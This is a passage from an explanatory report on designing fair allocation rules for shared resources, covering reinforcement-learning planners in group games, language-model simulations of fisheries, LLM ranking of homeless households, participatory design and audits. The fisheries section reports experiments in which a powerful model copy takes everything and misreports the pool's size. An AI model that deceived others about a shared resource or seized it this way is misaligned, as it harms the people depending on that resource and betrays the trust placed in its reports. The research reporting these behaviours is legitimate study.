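With $w=1$ everyone gets the same offer, and with $w=0$ offers are proportional to what players returned. The team also tested a mixed rule with $w=0.5$.

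Both extremes have a weakness. Under equal offers, a returned flower becomes 1.4 flowers, but the player who returned it gets only a quarter of them, or 0.35. Each player does better by keeping the flower, so the field soon empties. Under proportional offers, the player gets back all 1.4 as long as the field is below its limit, so players have a good reason to return flowers. But a player who returns nothing even once gets no offer in the next round, so has nothing to return and is out for the rest of the game.

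Training a planner takes far more games than people have time to play. Koster and colleagues therefore recorded 537 games and trained neural networks to imitate the players. The networks predicted how much a person would return, based on the current offers, everyone's previous returns and the size of the field. The researchers then trained the planner on these simulated players, rewarding it for the total number of flowers that all four players kept over 40 rounds, regardless of who kept them.

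In the first experiment, 640 new people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of the three simple rules and 40 under the planner. Groups under the planner earned about 150% more than those under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The equal and mixed rules had an even lower index, about 0.1, but mainly because everyone earned so little.

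Under the proportional rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part, and often with only one. Under the planner, 65% of games lasted all 40 rounds, more than half of them with all four players. But the planner did not keep significantly more players in the game than the mixed rule did.

The planner shared flowers more evenly when the field was full. When flowers were scarce, it favoured players who had returned the most and stopped making offers to those who gave little back. These exclusions typically lasted one to five rounds and ended with a more generous offer, so players who were selfish in one round lost some earnings but could rejoin the game later.

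### Turning the planner into a formula

A neural network's policy is hard to explain to the people it governs. Koster and colleagues therefore wrote a formula that imitates the planner's main habit. It uses the same equation for offers but lets $w$ depend on how full the field is:

$$w = \left(\frac{R_t}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

They chose the exponent, 22, by testing many values on the simulated players. This value makes the rule almost purely proportional until the field is nearly full. The invented example below shows the offers to four players, A to D, who contributed 50%, 30%, 20% and 0% of the flowers returned.

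| Flowers returned | Field next round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 130 | 182 | 85.3 | 53.5 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| 110 | 154 | 76.9 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 0.1 |

Players could return only whole flowers, so in the last row D cannot contribute and must wait until the others have refilled the field.

In a second experiment, groups under this formula earned about as much as groups under the planner, and their earnings were more equal. The team then trained a new planner on data from 990 games. Groups under the new planner earned somewhat more than groups under the formula, but their earnings were again less equal. Players still preferred the formula, rating it as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

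The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers told players how the formula would respond to the size of the field but told the planner's groups only that the planner aimed to help everyone earn as much as possible. So players may have liked the explanation as well as the offers. An agency would face much the same difference, since a formula is easier to explain in a leaflet than a trained planner.

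But the formula would be dangerous as a rule for drinking water. It shares equally in good times and rewards contributors in bad times. The drought rule on the communal ditches of Taos does roughly the reverse, because it puts every member's survival first. The game has no equivalent of survival, because a player left out for five rounds loses only a small amount of money. The planner also received data on what each player had returned but not why, so it could not distinguish a farmer whose crop had failed from one who was taking advantage of the neighbours.

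### Maximising earnings or winning votes

An earlier DeepMind project, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), instead trained a planner to win votes. In each round, one of four players received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players could put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and the planner divided the fund among them. Each group tried two ways of dividing the fund and then voted on which to use again.

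The planner learned to pay players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so a poor player who gave 2 coins out of 2 did well. Players who contributed less than about half their coins got almost nothing.

| Alternative | Votes for the planner |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of the fund | 66.2% |
| Everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in | 60.8% |
| Shares based on the fraction of coins contributed, with no penalty for low contributions | 54.5% |
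| A planner trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| People who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote | 62.4% |

When one player had 10 coins and the others had 2 each, the planner won 47.4% of the votes against the third alternative, which was not reliably different from an even split.

The fourth alternative, the planner trained on self-interested players, can favor the majority over a minority. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mainly the three poorer ones, who held three of the four votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less. *Deep mechanism design*, a later paper in this line of research, describes a dilemma in which paying people in proportion to what they put in loses the votes of the poorer majority, but sharing equally discourages the richer player from contributing.

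The richer player therefore had some protection, because the others needed that player's coins, which made up 10 of the group's 16 in the most unequal games. Farmers at the tail of Nepal's canals had similar protection as long as farmers at the head needed their labour.

A minority that has nothing the others need is much less safe under either reward. On the invented river, maximising total value gave the older community nothing because its water had the lowest price. A majority vote could produce the same result. The town and the irrigation district could outvote the community two to one and take all 100 units, since together they claim 120. In the 2025 game, maximising total earnings happened to produce fairly equal results, but every player in that game was equally able to replenish the field.

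Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained on votes could impose a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to its objective, as laws do. For the river, that could mean guaranteeing the community a minimum amount of water under its recognised right. The agency would have to set the minimum before training and keep it out of the vote.

### Users who share several pools

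Both games had a single pool, but a river basin has many overlapping ones. A farm may share a well with some neighbours and a canal with others. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated 50 users with an average of four neighbours each. Every user was the centre of a small pool shared with its neighbours. The users were simple programs that tended to copy neighbours who were doing better. Users with too few resources could not contribute.

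Equal sharing within each pool caused contributions to collapse. Under proportional sharing, about half the users contributed, and the Gini index reached about 0.65. Under a trained planner, nearly everyone contributed and the index was about 0.3 on networks where a few users had many neighbours.

The planner learned this only when the examples it imitated included the formula from Koster and colleagues' flower game. With that formula, training succeeded in seven of eight attempts. It failed in all eight attempts without examples, and in all eight when the planner imitated only equal and proportional sharing. Reinforcement learning improved on a rule that people had written, but in these tests it did not find a good one from scratch.

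Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner with a formula that mixes dividing a pool equally, dividing it by contribution, and giving it to the user at the centre. The mix depends on how well-off the users are and how many neighbours the central user has. When the researchers tried new networks and extended the simulation from 200 rounds to 20,000, the planner's results got worse on two of the four types of network, while the formula continued to work well.

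This is the second case where a readable formula was at least as useful as the neural network behind it. But this formula divides a pool differently depending on whether its central user has two neighbours or ten. A user's location would therefore affect its share, and an agency should disclose this before adopting such a rule.

### Language models that share a fishery

Other researchers have made language models the users of a shared resource. In GovSim (2024), the best-known simulation, groups of models had to manage a fishery, a pasture or pollution. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models tested could sustain the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of their harvests.

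Newer models are better at keeping a shared resource from running out. In Borah's own simulation, four copies of a model share a pool worth $120. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to the original $120. When all four copies had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison made the pool last 12 rounds in every run.

Borah then gave one copy more power than the others and measured how often the pool still lasted, averaging over eleven models.

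| What the powerful member can do | Fall in the survival rate |
|---|---|
| Choose last, after seeing what the others took | 34.5% |
| Choose last and take everything that remains | 72.7% |
| Do both and also misreport the size of the pool | 87.3% |

Each model had only five runs per condition, so the figures for individual models are rough. But the overall pattern resembles the result of a 2011 experiment with 280 people, in which Cox, Ostrom and Walker found that this kind of power also damaged cooperation among humans.

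GPT-4o-mini identified a sustainable harvest in all 50 test questions, yet it emptied the pool within a round or two when one copy of the model could take everything. Better arithmetic would therefore not have solved the problem. The Colombian firewood quota also failed, even though it was set at the right level.

Leaders who can only persuade may have a better effect. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidate models with attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed plans for managing a resource. The other models elected a leader by plurality vote, but every model still chose its own harvest privately. Elected leadership increased group welfare by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%. The groups most often elected candidates that aimed to benefit everyone.

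Punishment helps enforce norms in many human groups but has worked less well with some models. Borah cites a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models were less willing to pay to punish others and contributed less.

### Laws that do not name the loser

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five models write their own laws for a fishery as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and showed the models its immediate effects before they voted.

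When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the group reached the end without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five members, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

The models often proposed expelling members to reduce the demand for fish, but usually voted against it. To find out why, Rehm showed voters different versions of one law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named a member who would leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. About two-thirds of their written reasons for the delayed version mentioned the removal, so most had understood it.

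A rule with hidden priorities can be much easier to pass because nobody sees whom it will harm. Language models' votes are not evidence of how people would vote, but an agency could easily guard against this effect. For example, if a drought plan cuts "the newest rights" once a reservoir falls below a certain level, the agency could list the farms and towns that would lose water under current conditions.

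A reserve helped more than laws did. When the group started with 100 units in a common treasury, 27.5% of groups on the overstretched lake reached the end without starvation, and nearly all of those kept all five members. Giving the models more time to reason raised the share of groups that avoided starvation by the same amount, but all the groups that did so with more reasoning time survived by shrinking to fewer than five members.

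The results also cast doubt on using language models to predict what stakeholders will accept. Under severe scarcity, models agreed to their own expulsion 91% of the time when a sentence about duty to the community was added to the prompt, and 2.5% of the time when the added sentence was about self-interest. A planner who simulated farmers this way could get very different answers by changing one sentence.

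### Asking a language model who should get a home

Language models could also allocate resources themselves, and a caseworker with a long list may be tempted to ask one whom to house first. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,584 assessments of homeless adults, families and young people in St. Louis. The records were confidential, so the team used only two small models it could run on its own computers, one from Meta's Llama family and one from DeepSeek.

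Each model read the questionnaire answers of two households at a time and chose which to prioritise. Another program combined thousands of these choices into a ranking. The team ran the whole procedure twice and compared the rankings. In the table, 1 means both runs produced the same order and 0 means the orders were unrelated.

| Correlation between two runs | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
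| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The model's two runs ranked the young people in almost unrelated orders, so a person's place in the queue would have depended largely on which run the agency used. Each run compared only about 40% of the possible pairs, which may explain some of the disagreement, but that should have been enough to produce a stable order if the model's comparisons were consistent.

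The rankings also correlated only weakly with the local scores, including the VI-SPDAT (between −0.20 and 0.22). Those scores are flawed too, so the weak correlations don't prove that the models were wrong. The inconsistency among each model's own rankings is a more serious problem. Unanswered questions also influenced some of the rankings, so a person's reluctance to discuss drug use or abuse could have moved them up or down the list.

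In a second test, eight models, most of them larger, decided which household in each of ten published pairs should get long-term housing and which a shelter bed. The models mostly gave the same answer each time they saw the same pair. When they were not given a risk prediction, however, they favoured the household at greater risk in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others. An earlier study found similar behaviour in people without professional experience.

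When the models were given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight tended to give the housing to the household at lower risk. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the one at higher risk, which is closer to the policy homelessness agencies mostly follow. An agency that switched models could therefore reverse its principle for allocating homes without anyone deciding to.

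Pokharel and colleagues also describe work by Hosseini and Khanna (2025), who gave models simpler problems about dividing goods and money. The models could sometimes satisfy a single definition of fairness, but their choices often differed from people's and changed with the wording of the request or the assigned persona.

All these models are now old, and current ones may well be more consistent. An agency can check by having a model rank the same records several times, changing the order of the households and the wording of the instructions. Even perfect consistency would not show that the model applies the principle the agency wants. It would be safer for the agency to write the rule itself, use a language model only to extract facts from documents, and have ordinary software calculate the result. Some researchers instead use language models as mediators, so the claimants still make the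 decision.

### From the game to a river basin

The human experiments with trained planners are stronger evidence than the simulations, because people earned real money and their behaviour closely matched the predictions. In a further experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings grew from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule, so the planner's success was not just a novelty effect. However, all the participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and the researchers collected no data on age, gender or other characteristics that might affect how well the planner works.

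A basin agency would struggle to repeat the training. The 537 games used to build the first simulated players contain more than 21,000 rounds of sharing, but an agency that sets shares once a year has only a few decades of data. It would have to base its simulated farmers on surveys or economic theory, and a planner trained on them could exploit the ways they differ from real farmers.

Another difference is that the supply in the experiments grows when participants return flowers, whereas excluding a farmer who contributed little this year does not increase next winter's snow. The experiments are more relevant to resources that users can restore together, such as a canal that needs repairs or an aquifer they have agreed to refill.

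The players had no history with one another and no rights to the flowers. A planner given data only on recent contributions would give low priority to a Colorado River tribe that has a century-old right but no working canal. Unlike the players, basin users can also refuse an offer and demand a better one, or take the planner to court. They may respond to a rule imposed from outside by cooperating less than before.

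Games can still help an agency reject bad rules without a field trial. If a formula empties the pool even when the users are identical and the supply is known, there is little reason to try it on a river. If a formula passes, the agency could apply it to the basin's records from the past thirty years and publish what each claimant would have received each year. Claimants could then check their worst year before deciding whether to accept the formula.

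## Letting stakeholders shape the system

Claimants who can check a formula against past years can accept or reject it, but they may also want to change it. Agencies often invite people to help design an allocation system without saying which parts they can change. On the invented river, claimants could be allowed to change at least five parts.

| What participants can change | Example |
|---|---|
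| The list of claimants | Add the fish |
| The inputs | Correct the figure for the district's irrigated land |
| The weights | Count a unit of drinking water for more than a unit for crops |
| The sharing rule | Replace proportional cuts with equal awards |
| Whether to use the system at all | Keep the old rotation of turns |

Agencies accept stakeholders' corrections to the system's inputs most easily, because the agency still decides whose interests count and how much weight they get. Ostrom's principle that most people affected by the rules should help change them goes much further, because it gives stakeholders a say in those decisions too.

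### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation by hand, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often chose for convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

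*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent helping staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors design a program to recommend which organisations should receive donations. Each participant built a model of their own judgement, and the program used these models to vote on the participants' behalf.

1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews: travel time, number of clients, access to fresh food, income, poverty, weeks since the last donation, number of recent donations and type of food.
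2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients and said which should get the food. Software then found the weights that best matched the answers.
3. Participants who continued also wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor.
4. They saw how well both models predicted their answers to 50 new pairs, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten people chose the learned model and five their own rule.
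5. For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations. The program combines the rankings with the Borda count, the points method that Pitt and colleagues used for their software agents.
6. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with the reasons for each, and makes the final choice.

If there are $m$ organisations, and model $i$ has $v_i$ votes and puts organisation $x$ in place $k_i(x)$, the organisation's total is

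$$B(x) = \sum_i v_i\,\bigl(m - k_i(x)\bigr).$$

The participants also decided how many votes each group should have. All but one thought the number should depend on a group's role, and the program used the average of their answers. Dividing each group's votes by its number of models gives the weight of one person's judgement.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
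| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Participants gave the staff the most votes because the staff knew the whole operation, so one staff member's model counted for as much as the models of five recipient organisations. The people who eat the food had no models. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought most of them knew too little about the service to judge its effects on everyone else. The researchers therefore relied on recipient organisations to speak for them.

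The way people expressed their judgement also affected the weights. One staff member's handwritten rule favoured poor areas, but her learned model put more weight on travel time, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the learned model because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. With 15 votes at stake, her choice between the two could matter more than a recipient organisation's entire model.

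### What voting does to small groups

Suppose ten models with one vote each rank three organisations, which are near, midway and far from the donor.

| Models | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Near | Midway | Far |
| 3 | Midway | Near | Far |
| 3 | Far | Midway | Near |

The midway organisation wins with 13 points, ahead of the near one with 11 and the far one with 6. Without the last three models, the near one would have won by 11 to 10. Those three changed the result, but only in favour of their second choice. If the next hundred donations look the same, the far organisation gets none of them, because the same models vote every time. A lottery weighted by the models' first choices would send it about thirty.

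The real program had some protection against this because it ranked organisations partly by the time since their last donation, so one that had waited for weeks could rise. The staff, who had the most votes, gave this factor a lot of weight. But the top twelve often did not include any group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices too. Showing them would let a dispatcher notice when one group keeps losing.

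Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index of inequality (from 0 to 100) fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the program. The half of organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with an index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

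These figures probably overstate the program's performance a little. The simulation applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, and nobody had to accept or drive the simulated deliveries. The researchers planned to deploy the program next, so their study doesn't show whether the changes lasted.

Charity staff had expected volunteers to care most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One staff member concluded that she had mostly been hearing from the people who complained. A volunteer learned that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, the factors she cared about most. She trusted the charity less as a result, though she still considered the program fair.

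### Rewriting the housing interview in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, participants had more influence over the questions that homeless people answer than over what agencies do with the answers. A three-year project to revise the VI-SPDAT interview for single adults ended in 2023 with *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*. The researchers, most of them at two Los Angeles universities, recruited an advisory board that eventually had 20 members. Nearly three-quarters of the board had been homeless, and more than half worked for homelessness services. A separate planning group represented public agencies and funders.

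Both groups helped decide what the new score should predict. They settled on "adverse events" that appear in county records, such as jail stays, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and deaths. Analysts then looked for a shorter set of questions that predicted these events. When the analysts shared early results, group members said the list was too short and left out important subjects, so the analysts revised it. The final version has 19 questions instead of 35.

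The board rewrote most of the 19 questions to make them clearer and less likely to revive traumas or fears of stigma. Members voted on alternative wordings and tested them in role-play. They also helped change how staff conduct the interview. Staff should not hold it at a first meeting, should find a private place if they can, and should offer a break after difficult questions.

The team found that the old scoring predicted adverse events little better than random guessing. It also tended to give Black and Latino clients lower scores than white clients even when they were more likely to suffer them. On the team's measure, the new scoring reduced this bias from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino clients, while accuracy rose by 11%.

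These improvements are large, but the analysts estimated them by reweighting answers to the old questions. People may answer the reworded questions differently, and the team expects them to be more open about their problems. A pilot with 49 clients and 18 case managers found that both groups liked the changes, but it was far too small to test the predictions. The team recommends checking the records regularly to see who gets housing. Jail and hospital records also miss some kinds of harm, as they do in Allegheny County.

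By 2026 the new questions were in use or close to it. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, a notice for training sessions that April, describes a 19-item tool that replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults.

Officials may keep the team's questions more faithfully than they follow its advice about how to use the score. The team recommended putting higher scorers first, but warned that the score does not show which kind of housing someone needs, and it opposed any cut-off below which people become ineligible. Yet a July motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025) called the project a "new matching system", and the training notice says that the tool can help connect people to "the right type of housing". In December, the Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025) was still asking agencies to explain the project and the causes of vacancies in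 supportive housing. If officials treat the score as a matching tool, they could bring back score bands like those of the old interview, despite the board's improvements to the questions.

### Role-play and a water agreement in Bhutan

Companion modelling lets participants rethink the allocation rule. Researchers and local people build a simplified version of a shared resource, as a board game, a computer simulation or both. They play through several seasons, discuss what happened and change the model or the rules before playing again.

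In Bhutan's Lingmuteychu watershed, seven villages depend on one small stream to irrigate their rice terraces. Custom let the upstream village of Limbukha keep the water until the tenth day of the fifth lunar month. This often left the villages below without enough water when they needed to transplant their rice, and years of court cases had not settled the dispute.

*Companion Modelling for Collective Learning & Action in Water Management* (Barnaud, Promburom and colleagues, 2006) describes two rounds of games. In the 2003 round, farmers from Limbukha and Dompola, the next village downstream, chose crops and exchanged cards that stood for water. They played once talking only within their own village, once talking to the other village, and once with the villages' roles swapped. Limbukha's players found they could share water without losing income. The researchers had set the game's crop figures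 using trials on local farms, so this result had some basis in local farming conditions.

The villages agreed in discussion that Limbukha would release water five days earlier, according to the CGIAR Challenge Program on Water and Food's *Learning to Share Water in the Highlands of Bhutan*. But Limbukha's farmers still controlled the water under the old rule, and when the time came they refused to release it early, saying that nobody had signed a legal agreement.

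The second round, in 2005, included all seven villages. This time the players signed an agreement to create a watershed committee, and the villages then chose representatives and wrote bylaws. The committee began work that December. It has since overseen work to protect springs, repair an abandoned irrigation channel and build ponds in each village.

The computer's role is less clear. Gurung, Bousquet and Trébuil (2006), in *Companion modeling, conflict resolution, and institution building*, credit a method based on computer simulations of interacting users with helping resolve the dispute. But Barnaud and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, say the team built the computer model after the first game and used it mainly for academic purposes. The board game and the conversations around it probably did most to resolve the dispute.

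Government support helped too. Bhutan was preparing to give local users more control over water, so officials were ready to recognise the committee. The same approach produced discussion but no working rule at two sites in northern Thailand, where higher authorities offered less support. At one, players agreed to limit each farmer to three plots, then broke the limit in the game when crop prices were good.

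Evidence about whether the peace lasted is mixed. The two accounts of the committee come from the project's researchers and its funder, and the researchers monitored the effects of the second game for six months. *Provision of Access to Siphon Irrigation for Farmer Communities in Lingmutey-Chu Basin* (Rustogi, Wangdi and Lhendup, 2018) still describes conflict between upstream and downstream farmers. It reports that a new pipe, built partly to resolve existing conflicts with upstream users, brought water from a different canal in 2014 to 31 households at the tail of the stream, whose land would otherwise have lain fallow. Much of the paper's description of the dispute comes from a 2006 study, so it doesn't prove that the agreement failed, but the households' need for the pipe suggests that the committee had not secured enough water for everyone at the tail.

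### Shared models on larger rivers

A board game can work for seven villages, but a large basin needs another way to let people try out rules. The Bureau of Reclamation has gradually opened its long-range planning model for the Colorado River to outsiders. In the 1990s it replaced a program that was hard to modify with one that lets users edit the operating rules. State agencies, water districts and other federal agencies helped specify and test the new version. Mexico, the tribes and environmental groups did not take part.

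More people later gained access to the model. Mexico's water commission arranged training for its staff in 2008, and American officials gave them the model. Negotiators from both countries then used it to test proposals for a 2012 agreement, under which Mexico accepted smaller deliveries during shortages and could store water in Lake Mead. Since 2010, a technical working group has been open to anyone who asks to join, and its members can download the model and question its assumptions.

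This lets outsiders test a proposal themselves instead of taking the bureau's word for its effects, but it does not give them control of the official version. Using the model fully also requires a paid software licence and training, which favours groups that can afford consultants. A shared model also cannot make the parties agree on a rule, as the failure of the states' talks in 2026 showed.

The International Joint Commission, a Canadian and American body, regulates how much water leaves Lake Ontario through a dam on the St. Lawrence River. During a five-year study that began in 2000, people with interests in shoreline property, shipping, boating, hydropower and wetlands helped develop indicators of how water levels affected them. A shared model then scored possible plans on those indicators so that officials could compare them. This approach is known as shared-vision planning.

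The commission dropped its first proposal after strong public opposition. It eventually approved Plan 2014, which took effect in January 2017 and lets the lake rise and fall more naturally. That helps wetlands but was expected to increase damage to some shoreline property. Severe floods followed in 2017 and 2019, and New York State sued the commission. The commission blamed the floods on exceptionally wet conditions and began an expedited review of the plan in 2020.

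The indicators had at least made a hidden priority public, since shoreline owners could see beforehand that they were likely to lose something. But knowing about a loss doesn't compensate anyone for it. If a plan is expected to leave one group with more damage for everyone else's benefit, it needs to specify who pays for that damage, preferably before the first flood.

### Language models as mediators

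A language model can also help a group write a proposal without deciding the allocation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), with more than 5,000 participants in Britain. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these predictions to choose a draft, much as the food charity's program combined its models' votes. Participants then criticised the draft, and the system revised it.

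Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and groups tended to move closer to agreement. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. This is encouraging for minorities, whose views a summary might otherwise omit.

However, including a view in a statement is much easier than giving its holders a share of a scarce resource. The town and the irrigation district could endorse a statement that "recognises the older community's historic right" and still vote to give that community no water. The British participants were discussing public policy, and none stood to lose a harvest if the group disagreed with them. A water agency that tries this method could ask each claimant to approve the passage about its own claim. It should also show the proposed shares beside the statement, so that agreeable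 wording can't hide a large loss.

### Unpaid, symbolic or captured

Critics have long argued that participation can be for show. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens gained, and classed consultation without power over the result as tokenism. A workshop on the colour of a dashboard would satisfy many policies on stakeholder involvement without changing the weights the system gives to competing interests.

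Taking part also takes time. The food charity's participants received $10 an hour for sessions spread over a year, and eight of the 23 left before the end, although their early models still counted in the voting. All three staff members completed every session. The researchers recruited the other groups by emailing the charity's contacts and answered replies in the order they arrived. One participant was Asian and the rest were white. Lee and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and propose targeted recruitment. The Los Angeles team had more success with this approach. It contacted under-represented groups directly, and more than three-quarters of its board members came from racial or ethnic minorities.

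Influential people can also dominate a meeting that is open to everyone. In the Thai village of Mae Salaep, well-off farmers had installed irrigation pipes first and kept others from taking water upstream of them. A member of the local government proposed a single large reservoir. Other villagers feared it would benefit only a few, but did not dare to contradict him. The facilitator waited, asked for more suggestions and called a vote. Everyone voted for several small dams shared by groups of households. Barnaud and colleagues still worried that the official would build his reservoir, because he influenced the funding and the villagers depended on his goodwill.

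The best reply to these criticisms is that powerful groups influence a system with or without a workshop. Limbukha controlled the stream before the games began, and the charity's dispatchers already favoured the organisations they remembered. Participation gave others a chance to challenge those advantages. Villagers in Mae Salaep even changed the subject of the project by asking the researchers to work on water instead of soil erosion.

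That reply is convincing only when participants can change something that matters to them. An agency can make this easier to judge by stating at the start which of the five powers it is offering, paying people for their time, and publishing which suggestions it rejected and why. It should also say what happens if participants dislike the finished system. Lee and colleagues cite school-scheduling software in Boston that was meant to reduce racial disparities but didn't account for other things that mattered to residents, and the city dropped it after they objected. A vote before the launch would have let residents reject it without a public fight.

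## Checking a running system for hidden priorities

Residents need to know how a running system treats them, even if they voted for it before launch. An auditor can change the system's assumptions to see who gains and loses, compare groups at every stage, and work backwards from real decisions to the weights they imply. But the agency first has to choose the audit's question, because even a careful audit can miss a hidden priority if it addresses a different question.

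### The scope of the Colorado review

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Batch Peer Review for CRSS Modeling of Post-2026 Alternatives* (2026) covers the versions of the bureau's long-range Colorado River model built for each option in its draft environmental impact statement. Kevin Wheeler, an outside engineer, checked whether each version matched the description of its option and whether any mistakes substantively changed the output. The bureau excluded effects on resources from the review and told him not to comment on policy.

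Wheeler found nothing that would invalidate the results, but the bureau's table of his comments has 42 entries, some of them duplicates. The most significant problem affected three of the six models. In these, a rule that limits how much water some Upper Basin users can take sometimes ran more than once. Each extra run reduced their supply again and let more water reach Lake Powell. This happened in fewer than 0.2% of time steps, so the bureau did not rerun the models for the draft.

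That decision made sense if the aim was to project reservoir levels. But the error affected only nine diversions, two on the main river and seven on the San Juan. In some runs it occurred in up to 212 of the 400 simulated futures. An audit of who gains and who loses would also report how much water those nine diversions lost in the affected months.

At the bureau's request, Wheeler concentrated on the rules that differ between the options. He paid less attention to the logic they share, some of which dates from the 1970s. A notable amount of the model's logic is also undocumented. A priority built into the shared logic would affect every option, so comparing the options might not reveal it. He also compared inputs such as demand schedules with one another and with the bureau's documentation. These comparisons can confirm that every version uses the same figure for a tribe, but not that the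 figure is right.

Wheeler was the only reviewer, and he was a subcontractor to the firm supporting the bureau's impact statement. That work gave him useful knowledge of the options, but claimants who expect to lose water might trust the result more if they could choose a second reviewer. To its credit, the bureau published his report along with its replies.

### Changing the assumptions

A sensitivity test reruns a system with only one assumption changed. The Bureau of Reclamation varies river flows this way to see how much its projections depend on them. When the test is used to audit an allocation, the results should include each claimant's gain or loss as well as the state of the reservoirs.

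The table starts from the proportional rule, which on the invented river gives the town 22.2 units, the older community 33.3 and the irrigation district 44.4.

| Change | Town | Community | Irrigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river supplies 90 units instead of 100 | −2.2 | −3.3 | −4.4 |
| The irrigators' claim is 72 instead of 80 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −2.6 |
| The register lists the community's current use, 35, instead of its right, 60 | +3.6 | −10.8 | +7.2 |
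| Equal awards replace the proportional rule | +11.1 | 0 | −11.1 |

The community loses three times as much when its use is listed instead of its right as it does when the river's flow falls by a tenth. An agency that tested only its supply forecast would miss this.

Changing one assumption at a time can also mislead. The table entry that most reduces the community's allocation has no effect under equal awards, where the community gets 33.3 units whether the register lists 60 or 35. The auditor should therefore also test the most disputed assumptions in pairs. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs, which is manageable for most models. For weights and prices, it is more useful to report the value at which the allocation changes.

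A sensitivity test shows which choices matter and to whom, but not which choice is correct. It covers only the assumptions someone thought to vary. Letting each claimant nominate one assumption and a range of values to test would make the test harder for the agency to steer.

### Comparing groups at every stage

The next step is to follow groups of people from application to outcome. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for housing.

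| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's pass rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Scored high enough | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Met the eligibility rules | 240 | 180 | 0.75 |
| Received an offer | 120 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Moved in | 108 | 72 | 0.89 |

An audit of the score alone would find no difference, yet people in group B are two-thirds as likely to get a home (0.75 × 0.89 = 0.67). Most of the gap arises when staff apply the eligibility rules, so adjusting the score would be an odd way to fix it.

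The auditor should repeat the table for each route through the system, including any fallback for missing data. In Allegheny County, most of the racial gap in enrolment arose among people who took the fallback survey. A water agency that reuses last year's shares when a meter fails should likewise check whose meters fail most often.

Fallback routes often involve few people, which limits what the comparison can prove. If 20 people from each group take a survey and the agency accepts six from one group and three from the other, the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out people who never applied, so the auditor needs an outside estimate of how many could have. Since the groups may differ in need, acceptance rates alone can't show whether the treatment was fair, even when they are equal.

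To make these comparisons, an agency needs data on characteristics such as race or disability, which privacy law often restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, to make such data easier to use. Organisations that supply or use AI systems may now, as an exception, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep other parties from accessing it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The ban on access could make it harder for an independent auditor to repeat the test, so the auditor may have to design the comparison and let the agency's staff run it.

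### Inferring weights from decisions

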